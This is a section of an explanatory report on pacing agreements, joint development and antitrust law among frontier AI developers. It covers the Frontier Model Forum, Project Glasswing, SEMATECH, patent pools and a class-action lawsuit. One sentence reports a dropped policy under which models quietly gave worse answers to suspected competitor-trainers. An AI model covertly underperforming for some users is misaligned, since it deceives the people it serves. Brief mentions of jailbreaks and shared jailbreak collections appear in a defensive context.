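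Pacing could help or hurt challengers, depending on what the rules require. A limit on speed hurts the leaders most. Paperwork, audits and evaluators cost a small company roughly as much as a big one, so they take up a larger share of the small company's budget. If Anthropic's contract with Accenture is any guide, evaluators could cost $200 million a year, a fifth of the budget of a start-up that spends $1 billion. If the rules applied only to the most capable models, the start-up would avoid that cost until it caught up. It would then have to pay for evaluators and slow down just as it became a serious competitor.

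Members' incentives also depend on which developers the rules cover. If challengers are exempt from every limit, each leader risks losing ground to them as well as to the other leaders, so it has less reason to stay in the pact. Covering challengers too makes the pact easier to keep, but it also makes the pact look more like the cartel its critics describe.

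## Joint development among rivals

In a pacing agreement, every member gives something up and has to trust the others to do the same. Joint development offers members something in return, such as an early warning, access to a better model or the results of research they couldn't pay for alone. Forms of joint development differ in how much rivals have to reveal and in whether the arrangement would still work if anyone could join.

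| Arrangement | What the firms share | Who can take part | Does it depend on keeping outsiders out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of safety and security information | Warnings, known attacks, test results | Firms that can keep the information confidential | No, although it has to keep out would-be attackers |
| Restricted access to one firm's model | Use of the model, but not its weights or training methods | Customers the owner approves | Yes, for as long as the owner thinks a general release is unsafe |
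| Open development | Weights, and sometimes code and data | Anyone | No |
| Pooled research project | Staff, money, chips, methods and results | The founders and anyone they admit | Only if members want to stay ahead or control the pace |

### Exchanging warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a non-profit to work on safety. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the Forum's director listed all six as members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026).

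In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists them as flaws in models, threats from people trying to break into models or tamper with them, and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at hacking or at developing chemical weapons. A typical flaw is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Jailbreaks that work on one company's model often work on another's, so a warning can help a rival a lot with little disadvantage to the sender. Dangerous capabilities are more awkward to report, because a developer that warns the others about its new model's hacking skill also tells them what they could achieve.

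Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety procedures, according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum also planned to try the exchange with frontier developers that aren't members. Although these developers would be competitors, each would contribute its own warnings, so the exchange becomes more useful as it grows.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* still lists the same three categories and doesn't mention training methods or computing power, so the members are far from building AI together. A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the agreement's full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how firmly it binds the members. Sharing with governments is voluntary too. Frontier Model Forum (2026) suggests that a developer might informally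 brief an agency about a new capability or early results from its own safety tests.

The Forum has found a more commercial use as well. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies had begun using it to help one another detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. A company that wants to distil several American models can open accounts with all their developers, each of which sees only part of what it is doing. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 30% chance of noticing. If whoever notices warns the others, the chance that all three find out rises from under 3% to 66%. (The 30% is invented.)

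Information-sharing of this kind hinders outsiders whatever their attitude to safety, so it is a modest exception to premise 3, that members can't exclude outsiders. Members have little reason to cheat, because blocking distillers also protects a developer's own models, although it loses the developer some paying customers. But SpaceXAI isn't a member of the Forum, and distillers could turn to it if it had an equally good model and weaker defences.

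### Agreeing on standards

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also want to set common safety standards. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, who proposed a self-regulating body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. In late September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without the government and hoped to start by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but it isn't clear how it would enforce them.

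A standards body gains nothing by leaving developers out, because any developer that ignores the standards can undercut those that pay to meet them. OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. It proposed requiring developers to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

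To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the i-th token a probability pᵢ before seeing it, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ].

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI decided to publish its progress on this measure, although competitors could learn from it.

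Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that every developer can calculate, but developers would have to use the same text, keep it out of their training data and allow for the different ways their models divide words into tokens. Perplexity is also a better guide to the first stage of training than to later ones. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could build a considerably more dangerous model without its perplexity falling to the threshold.

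### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic offered some companies, including direct competitors, access to a model it didn't intend to release. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, one of which had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain such software to fix it before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also got access.

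Partners were to use the model for defensive security work and, as far as they could, share what they learned with one another. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Participants got neither the weights nor the training methods, so Glasswing is a joint security project rather than joint development of AI.

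Madhavi Singh, writing in the online magazine *ProMarket*, warns that Anthropic's group could become a front for an illegal cartel. Its members, some of the world's most powerful companies, were exchanging technical information in private, which she thinks could lead them to align their behaviour in other ways. They could also fix flaws in their products before competitors had the chance. Google could secure its browser while smaller browser makers waited, and CrowdStrike had a tool that smaller security firms lacked. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle weren't in the group, and Singh found no clear account of how Anthropic had chosen its members. She also doubts the danger was as great as Anthropic claimed, since OpenAI had once held back GPT-2 as too dangerous and little harm followed when it was released.

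As a remedy, she proposes that the companies ask the Justice Department to review the project in advance. Officials could then limit how long the exclusive access lasted and what partners told one another, and decide whether partners could use the model to improve their products. She also points to plans for an information-sharing centre under the Department of Homeland Security, which would reduce the need for a private group.

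The partners did get a head start, and security conventions can lengthen it. According to Anthropic's first update on the project, researchers normally wait 90 days after finding a flaw before they publish it, or about 45 days after a repair becomes available. But outsiders also benefit when a partner repairs software that everyone uses. Anthropic decided to hold Mythos back on its own, without an agreement among the partners, and lost sales as a result. Glasswing would become a cartel only if partners used it to agree on something else, such as prices or which customers to serve, and there is no public evidence that they have.

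Access has also become less exclusive. Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. On 9 June, two months after Glasswing began, Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, on general sale. Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, while existing users of Mythos Preview got Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing members into a larger programme with three levels of access. Any security team can apply to the programme, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

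But the government can overrule Anthropic. In June an American order restricted foreign access to Glasswing, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone in response. Hale (2026) reported in *'Way out of line'* that the order had led to a lawsuit against the government. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models, but a partner that planned its security around Mythos would have learned that neither it nor Anthropic had the final say over access.

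An owner can also attach conditions that protect its lead. Anthropic once had a policy that let its models quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. According to Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, it dropped the policy after researchers objected. Partners in a restricted-access scheme would struggle to detect such treatment.

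### Developing in the open

On 24 July 2026, while Anthropic was still deciding who could use its strongest model, a group of companies published an open letter, organised by Microsoft, in defence of open weights. Its 235 signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, the Linux Foundation, the start-up investor Y Combinator and, a little later, OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thinks they wanted to discourage the government from banning or limiting open models on safety grounds. The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few providers weakens competition and creates single points of failure. They also argued that open weights let many more people look for flaws and develop safeguards.

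The signatories also defended distillation as a normal way to improve models and urged policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They included three of the Forum's six members (Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI), although OpenAI was working with rivals to stop unauthorised distillation of its own models. Those positions are compatible as long as everyone agrees on which uses are legitimate, but a developer and its competitors are unlikely to agree on that.

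Several signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers. Anthropic, which makes money from closed models, didn't sign. Three days later it said that it had never advocated a ban on open weights but wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Amodei repeated his fears that authoritarian governments would build stronger models than America's and that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

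*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, came out four days after the open-weights letter. Willison describes its signatories as employees of frontier AI companies. They included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which backed the open-weights letter. Pachocki and the company may agree that open models are good and that the frontier is moving too fast. But if a developer published the weights of a frontier model, nobody could take them back, and people outside the pacing agreement could keep improving the model.

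An open project doesn't need to exclude anyone and has no way to, so it is easy to join but useless for protecting a lead. It is also hard to fund, because a company that pays nothing gets the same results as one that pays a lot. The open-weights letter didn't commit its signatories to spend anything.

Konwinski proposes a better-funded version, a research commons that would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale compute, access to the best models and operational support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He accepts that the commons wouldn't match the budgets of the largest developers, since a new frontier model costs billions of dollars in total, but he hopes that limited resources would lead its researchers to ideas the big companies overlook. The commons could keep a price cartel from charging much for older models. It would have more trouble overtaking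 members of a pacing agreement, unless one of those ideas greatly reduced the compute it needed.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a far more drastic promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The clause is still in the published Charter after the company's 2025 restructuring.

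The promise is meant to stop a race in its last stage, when developers would be most tempted to skimp on safety. It doesn't require the other project to promise anything in return, and it would remove OpenAI as a competitor even if others kept racing. But OpenAI decides whether another project is safe enough and close enough to qualify. The project would also have to want OpenAI's help, and OpenAI's investors would have to tolerate the arrangement.

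The clause is also hard to apply in a close race. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could reasonably say that neither rival is clearly ahead of it, so the clause doesn't apply. It could equally say that both rivals meet the typical condition, but then it isn't obvious which one to assist. The clause is clearest when one careful project is far ahead, which is also when the race is least dangerous.

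OpenAI's later statements put less weight on joining forces. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) doesn't repeat the Charter's promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. He also promises to resist the concentration of power in a few hands, which a merger of leading projects would probably increase. OpenAI's November statement called for developers to keep competing while they agree on common standards. The promise still stands, but nothing in these documents suggests that the company is preparing to carry it out.

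### What a pooled laboratory would have to settle

If the leading developers built a model together, they could contribute money, staff, chips, data and private methods. Chips are the easiest to count. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, 2.6 times as many as OpenAI alone. If a joint laboratory devoted the same share of its compute to training as OpenAI does, Ho and colleagues' equation implies that its model would be about three and a half months ahead of what OpenAI could build by itself. The gain would be just under four months for Google DeepMind and about five for Anthropic.

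That is a modest reward for giving up an independent model. Sharing private methods could add as much or more. By the same equation, a method that halves the compute needed for a given result is worth about two and a half months to a member that lacks it, so two such methods would be worth more to OpenAI than all of its partners' chips. The members with the best methods would therefore contribute the most and might reasonably expect a larger share of the laboratory.

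Members who jointly own a model must decide who sells it. If each member sells its own products based on the model, competition between nearly identical products would leave little profit to cover their costs. If the joint laboratory sells the model and divides the income, the members keep the profit but customers have only one seller. The members could share only the underlying model and compete on finished products, but they would still have to decide together when to release the model.

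A member might also leave with the knowledge it had gained. The laboratory could keep the weights on its own servers, let members use the model without copying it, and keep any chips they had paid for, but it couldn't take back what their engineers had learned. Only the loss of future results would then deter a member from leaving, and only while those results were worth more than what it could gain alone. A member that already knew how to build a system able to do most AI research by itself would have much less reason to stay.

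Some proposals would have governments run the joint laboratory, often on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954. Its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Because the results are public, a country that leaves can't take secrets with it. But publishing also gives up control over who uses the results, which would be harder to accept for AI that can find thousands of flaws in other people's software.

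In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a secure, closed laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would share the benefits and enforce a ban on everyone else. Of all the arrangements here, this one depends most on excluding outsiders, which a voluntary pact among companies couldn't do. Nearly every country with enough chips to develop advanced AI would also have to join, or at least accept the ban. A member that left would take its scientists with it, so the others would have to be willing to enforce the ban against a former partner.

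### SEMATECH

Rivals have pooled research before with their government's help. In 1987, when American chip makers were losing ground to Japanese ones, fourteen American companies, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded a joint research company called SEMATECH. The Defense Department paid about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. More than half of the 400 or so technical staff were on loan from member companies for six to thirty months, and they took what they had learned back to those companies.

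SEMATECH's founders had planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but the member companies didn't want to show one another their best ones. The consortium soon shifted its focus to chip-making equipment, which all the members bought and none sold. It paid American equipment makers to improve their machines, tested the results and helped members tell suppliers about their equipment needs for the next few years. In 1993 it met its main technical goal of making circuits with features 0.35 micrometres wide using American equipment.

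Foreign-owned companies couldn't join at first, and some small American chip makers thought the minimum payment too high. The head of one of these small companies, Cypress Semiconductor, complained that members got new machines before he did. But equipment makers wanted as many customers as possible, so the improvements eventually reached outsiders too.

Three members left in 1992 and 1993, and SEMATECH carried on without them. The knowledge they took with them did the others little harm, because members had never shared their most valuable processes. In 1996 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that membership had cut companies' total research spending by about $300 million a year, which they interpreted as a sign that members were avoiding duplicate work. American chip makers recovered in the early 1990s, but economists disagree about how much SEMATECH contributed. Demand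 had also shifted towards the processors that Intel made, and Korean companies were taking the memory market from Japanese ones.

Federal funding ended in 1996, and SEMATECH later admitted foreign companies. By then members valued it enough to pay for it themselves.

### The aircraft patent pool

The American aircraft industry had a different problem in 1917. Wright-Martin owned the Wright brothers' patent on controlling an aircraft in flight, and Curtiss owned several other important patents. Wright-Martin had demanded 5% of every manufacturer's sales, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. The United States was entering the First World War and needed thousands of aircraft. Historians dispute how much the patents had held up production, but the government was worried enough that Congress provided $1 million to buy or seize them.

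With government encouragement, manufacturers formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association that July. Members licensed their aircraft patents to one another and paid $200 for each aircraft they built. Wright-Martin received $135 of this, Curtiss $40 and the association $25. A small company building ten aircraft a year would have paid $2,000 instead of $10,000. Payments to Wright-Martin and Curtiss would end when each had received $2 million or its patents had expired. After public criticism, the association reduced the charges during the war.

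Members shared little except permission to use inventions. They kept their own factories, designs and engineers, and any manufacturer could join on the same terms, so the pool made it easier to enter the industry. Independent inventors had more reason to complain than manufacturers did, because a group that already shared so many patents could more easily do without theirs. The pool was dissolved in 1975 after the Justice Department sued, arguing that companies had less reason to compete in research if they had to share the results.

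### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI developers couldn't copy the aircraft patent pool directly, because patents do little to stop them from using each other's methods. A patent makes an invention public and lets its owner stop others from using it, so a patent pool only has to grant permission. AI developers rely on secrecy instead, so they would have to reveal their methods to pool them. A court can order a former member to stop using a patented invention, but the member's engineers would still know any training methods they had learned.

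SEMATECH is a better guide, since its members also wanted to protect their secrets. Its history suggests that developers would cooperate most easily on things they all need but don't compete on, such as defences against theft, tests for dangerous abilities and tools for keeping large data centres running. The Forum's agreement fits this pattern. Cooperating on training methods would be harder, because they largely determine how good a developer's product is.

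Governments also had more influence over those industries than they have over AI. In 1917 the government was by far the largest buyer of aircraft and had the money to take over the patents. In 1987 it could cover half the cost of a joint laboratory for $100 million a year. That is worth nearly $300 million now, or about 2% of what Anthropic agreed to pay each year for the two Colossus data centres. A government that wanted to keep AI developers in a pact would have to spend far more or use its legal powers.

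Both of the older arrangements were also meant to speed up work. The government wanted more aircraft, and SEMATECH's members wanted better machines sooner, so nobody minded if one company worked harder than the rest. In a joint project meant to slow AI down, a company that did so would be breaking the agreement.

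## Antitrust law and government backing

American courts would do little to stop or punish a developer that broke a pacing agreement. They don't enforce contracts that illegally restrain trade, so the developer's partners couldn't sue it for damages or get an order making it slow down. The partners could only speed up too, resuming the race they had agreed to avoid.

Cartel contracts were once enforceable in Germany. In 1897, the country's highest court upheld a contract among wood-pulp makers in Saxony, allowing their cartel to collect penalties from a member that had sold pulp on its own. An official survey counted nearly 400 German cartels in 1905. Tariffs also encouraged cartels, but the penalties gave members a reason not to cheat.

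An illegal pact also exposes its members to fines and to lawsuits from customers. The members need records to check on one another, and a court can use the same records as evidence against them. American and European authorities let the first member that confesses escape fines, so a member that wants to leave can protect itself by reporting the others.

The condition for a stable cartel can include these risks. Suppose that in each period there is a probability ℓ that a court ends the pact and fines every member F times its profit per period, and that a cheat escapes the fine by confessing. With n members, a discount factor of δ and a probability h that an outsider ends the pact, no member gains by cheating if

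δ(1 − ℓ)(1 − h) ≥ 1 − (1 − ℓF)/n.

At a discount factor of 0.95, four members that face no legal risk can tolerate an h of 21% per quarter. If every quarter brings a 5% chance of a fine worth nine months' profit, they can tolerate only 13%. (The 5% and the nine months are invented.)

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements between separate parties. A company that decides by itself to delay a model doesn't violate Section 1, even if its customers are worse off.

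Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Plaintiffs seldom win these cases, because they usually have to show that the defendants have power over a market and have used it to harm competition. For a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, courts apply the *per se rule* and treat the agreement as illegal regardless of why the companies made it.

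A company that joins a cartel can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, and its executives can go to prison for up to ten years. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each cartel member is liable for the whole amount.

Joint research gets milder treatment under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA). Congress passed the original version in 1984 because companies said fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. Courts must judge a qualifying research venture by the rule of reason, and if its members have notified the authorities, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. Rivals could use this protection for a joint laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities. But the act excludes agreements to restrict output, as Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, so it offers little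 protection to rivals who agree to do less research.

### How a court might treat a pacing agreement

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) applies these rules to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities would stop work on it and notify the other developers, which would stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves.

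| Arrangement | Have rivals agreed with one another? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | No | Low |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can order pauses | Arguably, because one firm's failed test stops another firm's work | Moderate |
| Developers promise one another to pause | Yes | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| A statute requires every developer to pause | No, they are obeying the law | Low |

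A pact holds best when members make firm promises, inspect one another and punish cheats. Felstead observes that these features also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. An informal understanding would carry less legal risk, but members could break it more easily.

A court could regard a joint pause as a limit on output, which usually falls under the per se rule, but judges hesitate to apply that rule to unfamiliar arrangements. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games because a sports league can't exist without some cooperation among its teams, though it still ruled against the NCAA.

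If a court applied the rule of reason, developers would have to explain why a slower pace helps competition, and arguing that it makes people safer would not be enough. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the engineers could not override that decision. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the prospect of years of litigation.

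A pact that tried to exclude outsiders would face even greater legal risk. If members persuaded cloud companies not to rent chips to a competitor, the competitor could sue them for organising a boycott. Antitrust law therefore supports premise 3, that members can't exclude outsiders or punish them for competing, at least for private pacts inside the United States.

Even OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that is close to building AGI could raise antitrust problems. OpenAI can decide alone to stop competing, but it needs the rival's consent to assist it. Once the two had settled the details, Felstead argues, a court might treat their arrangement as an agreement to keep OpenAI's product off the market.

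### Buist v. Anthropic

The first lawsuit over pacing came six days after Amodei's September essay. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to one of these services since 12 September, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026).

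The plaintiffs allege that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the supportive replies from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis as the acceptance. According to Tom's Hardware in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they also say the coordination began in July, when people at leading AI companies signed a statement about the competitive pressure that keeps any one company from slowing down.

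The plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports, and cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they take the request for an antitrust waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. Amodei had written that companies would need a waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI needn't wait for one, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that the companies meant to go ahead anyway.

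The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies invented the danger, and they accept that any company may slow down by itself for safety's sake. They argue that rivals can't "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects such requests.

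The plaintiffs allege that subscribers get slower improvements for their money. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a slowdown makes a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less. Each subscriber loses $1 a month, or $3 after trebling, so a year's damages for 20 million subscribers would be $720 million, only about a twentieth of what Anthropic agreed to pay each year for SpaceXAI's data centres. An injunction could matter more. The plaintiffs want the court to forbid joint limits on development speed, computing and training capacity, and release dates, which would rule out most of the promises a pacing agreement might contain.

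One of the case's two main weaknesses is that the companies may never have agreed to anything. Altman and the others praised the idea of pacing but didn't say what the pace should be, and a company that asks for a waiver may not yet have done what the waiver would allow. The plaintiffs don't necessarily need a signed contract, though. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had all received the same letter of demands and then acted alike. AI developers have not acted alike so far. Anthropic postponed a training run, while Google released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November.

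The other weakness is proof of harm. When the plaintiffs sued, the alleged agreement was less than a week old, and nobody could have bought a noticeably worse product because of it. The plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have become without the agreement. Judge Rita Lin recently dismissed a similar claim, in which consumers alleged that Google's deals to be the default search engine had stifled innovation. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the consumers had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines to choose from. Subscribers to AI services will have the same difficulty unless they can connect a particular delay to a joint decision.

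SpaceXAI tried to get out of the case by invoking arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and didn't decide whether the companies had made an agreement or harmed anyone.

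### Do developers need a waiver?

Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He didn't ask for permission to fix prices, but his request still met resistance from officials, lawmakers and smaller companies.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He explains in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that the regulation would keep new competitors out. He was giving a personal opinion, but his agency shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with similar commercial interests shouldn't write the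 rules behind a waiver. Members of Congress also worried about helping the biggest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

The Justice Department was more open to discussion. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of its antitrust division, was asked about rivals joining forces against Chinese distillation. He said the division was monitoring such cooperation but that he was open to creative solutions, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In September Stanley Woodward, who by then ran the division, said it was considering new guidance on AI threats and would meet any frontier developer with a concern, but that none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and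 regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). This is a much bigger request than a waiver for conversations.

Former officials thought a waiver was unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety and security. Lina Khan, the previous head of the FTC, pointed out that AI companies aren't exempt from existing laws against dangerous products.

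Kanter's view is well supported when the cooperation consists of sharing warnings. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyberattacks. This covered details such as malware signatures, not prices, output or business plans. Sharing jailbreaks among AI developers is very similar. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

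Felstead argues for a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects conduct meeting set conditions, because fear of a lawsuit can stop companies from cooperating even when they would win. He suggests that antitrust worries may be why OpenAI and Anthropic used only models they had already released when they tested each other's models in 2025. Companies also have less official guidance since the authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The authorities began asking for comments on a replacement in February 2026. They had not issued one by July, according to *The "Safety" Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral.

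He suggests several ways to reduce the uncertainty. Congress could amend the NCRPA to permit temporary, reviewable limits on output in response to specific dangers. It could also follow the model of a 2015 law that exempted the sharing of information on cyber threats from antitrust law. The authorities could publish new guidelines, or developers could ask the Justice Department for a *business review*, in which the department says whether it would currently object to a particular plan.

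Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance to an exemption, although the Chamber gave no count. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. Another doubted that guidance could let the authorities trade competition for safety, given the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

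Guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. A favourable letter from the Justice Department might influence a judge in a case like Buist, but it wouldn't prevent the case. Only Congress can give developers reliable protection for a joint limit on pace. They probably don't need a new law to share warnings, and Lehane's account suggests that fear of lawsuits hadn't stopped them from doing so.

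### Two pacts among car makers

An agreement among AI developers to slow down their technology would resemble one that the Justice Department alleged among carmakers in 1969. In January of that year, it sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had researched exhaust fumes jointly since the 1950s and had agreed to share their patents free of charge. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing or installing pollution controls.

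One device fed fumes from the crankcase back into the engine to be burned. According to the government, the companies could have fitted it to cars nationwide for the 1962 model year, but agreed to wait until 1963. They also allegedly agreed to tell California that devices to clean exhaust gases couldn't be ready before the 1967 models.

Outsiders upset that plan. California law made exhaust controls compulsory once the state's regulator had approved at least two devices. In 1964 the regulator approved four, all from companies that didn't make cars. The car makers then found they could fit their own systems to their 1966 models. The outsiders succeeded only because the state required every car maker to meet the standard they had shown to be possible, since few drivers would have paid extra to clean other people's air.

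The car makers settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting anything. They promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls, accepted limits on exchanging confidential research, and agreed to license the relevant patents to anyone free of charge. The settlement didn't establish whether the allegations were true, so it is a weak legal precedent. But it shows that American officials will treat an agreement to innovate more slowly as an antitrust matter even when nobody has fixed a price. It also shows how companies that share research can end up delaying innovation together. The Justice Department later saw the same danger in the aircraft patent pool.

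The European Commission reached a formal decision in a similar case in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had held technical meetings about cleaning the exhaust of diesel cars. Their systems injected a fluid called AdBlue to break down nitrogen oxides, and a car with a bigger tank could clean its exhaust more thoroughly or go longer between refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none would clean its exhaust much better than the law required. This conduct lasted from June 2009 to October 2014.

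The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel only for restricting technical development, so it reduced the fines by a fifth. A cartel on AI capabilities couldn't count on the same discount.

The Commission did not object to the companies agreeing on a standard nozzle for filling the tank and on the quality of the fluid, or to their jointly developing software for controlling the dose. AI developers could draw a similar line between a common format for reporting incidents and an agreement on how capable next year's models may be.

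In both cases the companies allegedly held back equipment that would have protected the public, whereas members of a pacing agreement would hold back products they consider dangerous. That is a strong moral difference, but American courts might give it little weight, for the reason they gave the engineers. European law explicitly forbids agreements that limit technical development, but it can exempt an agreement that benefits consumers enough and restricts competition no more than necessary. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the EU's top antitrust enforcer is unlikely to welcome a slowdown on those grounds.

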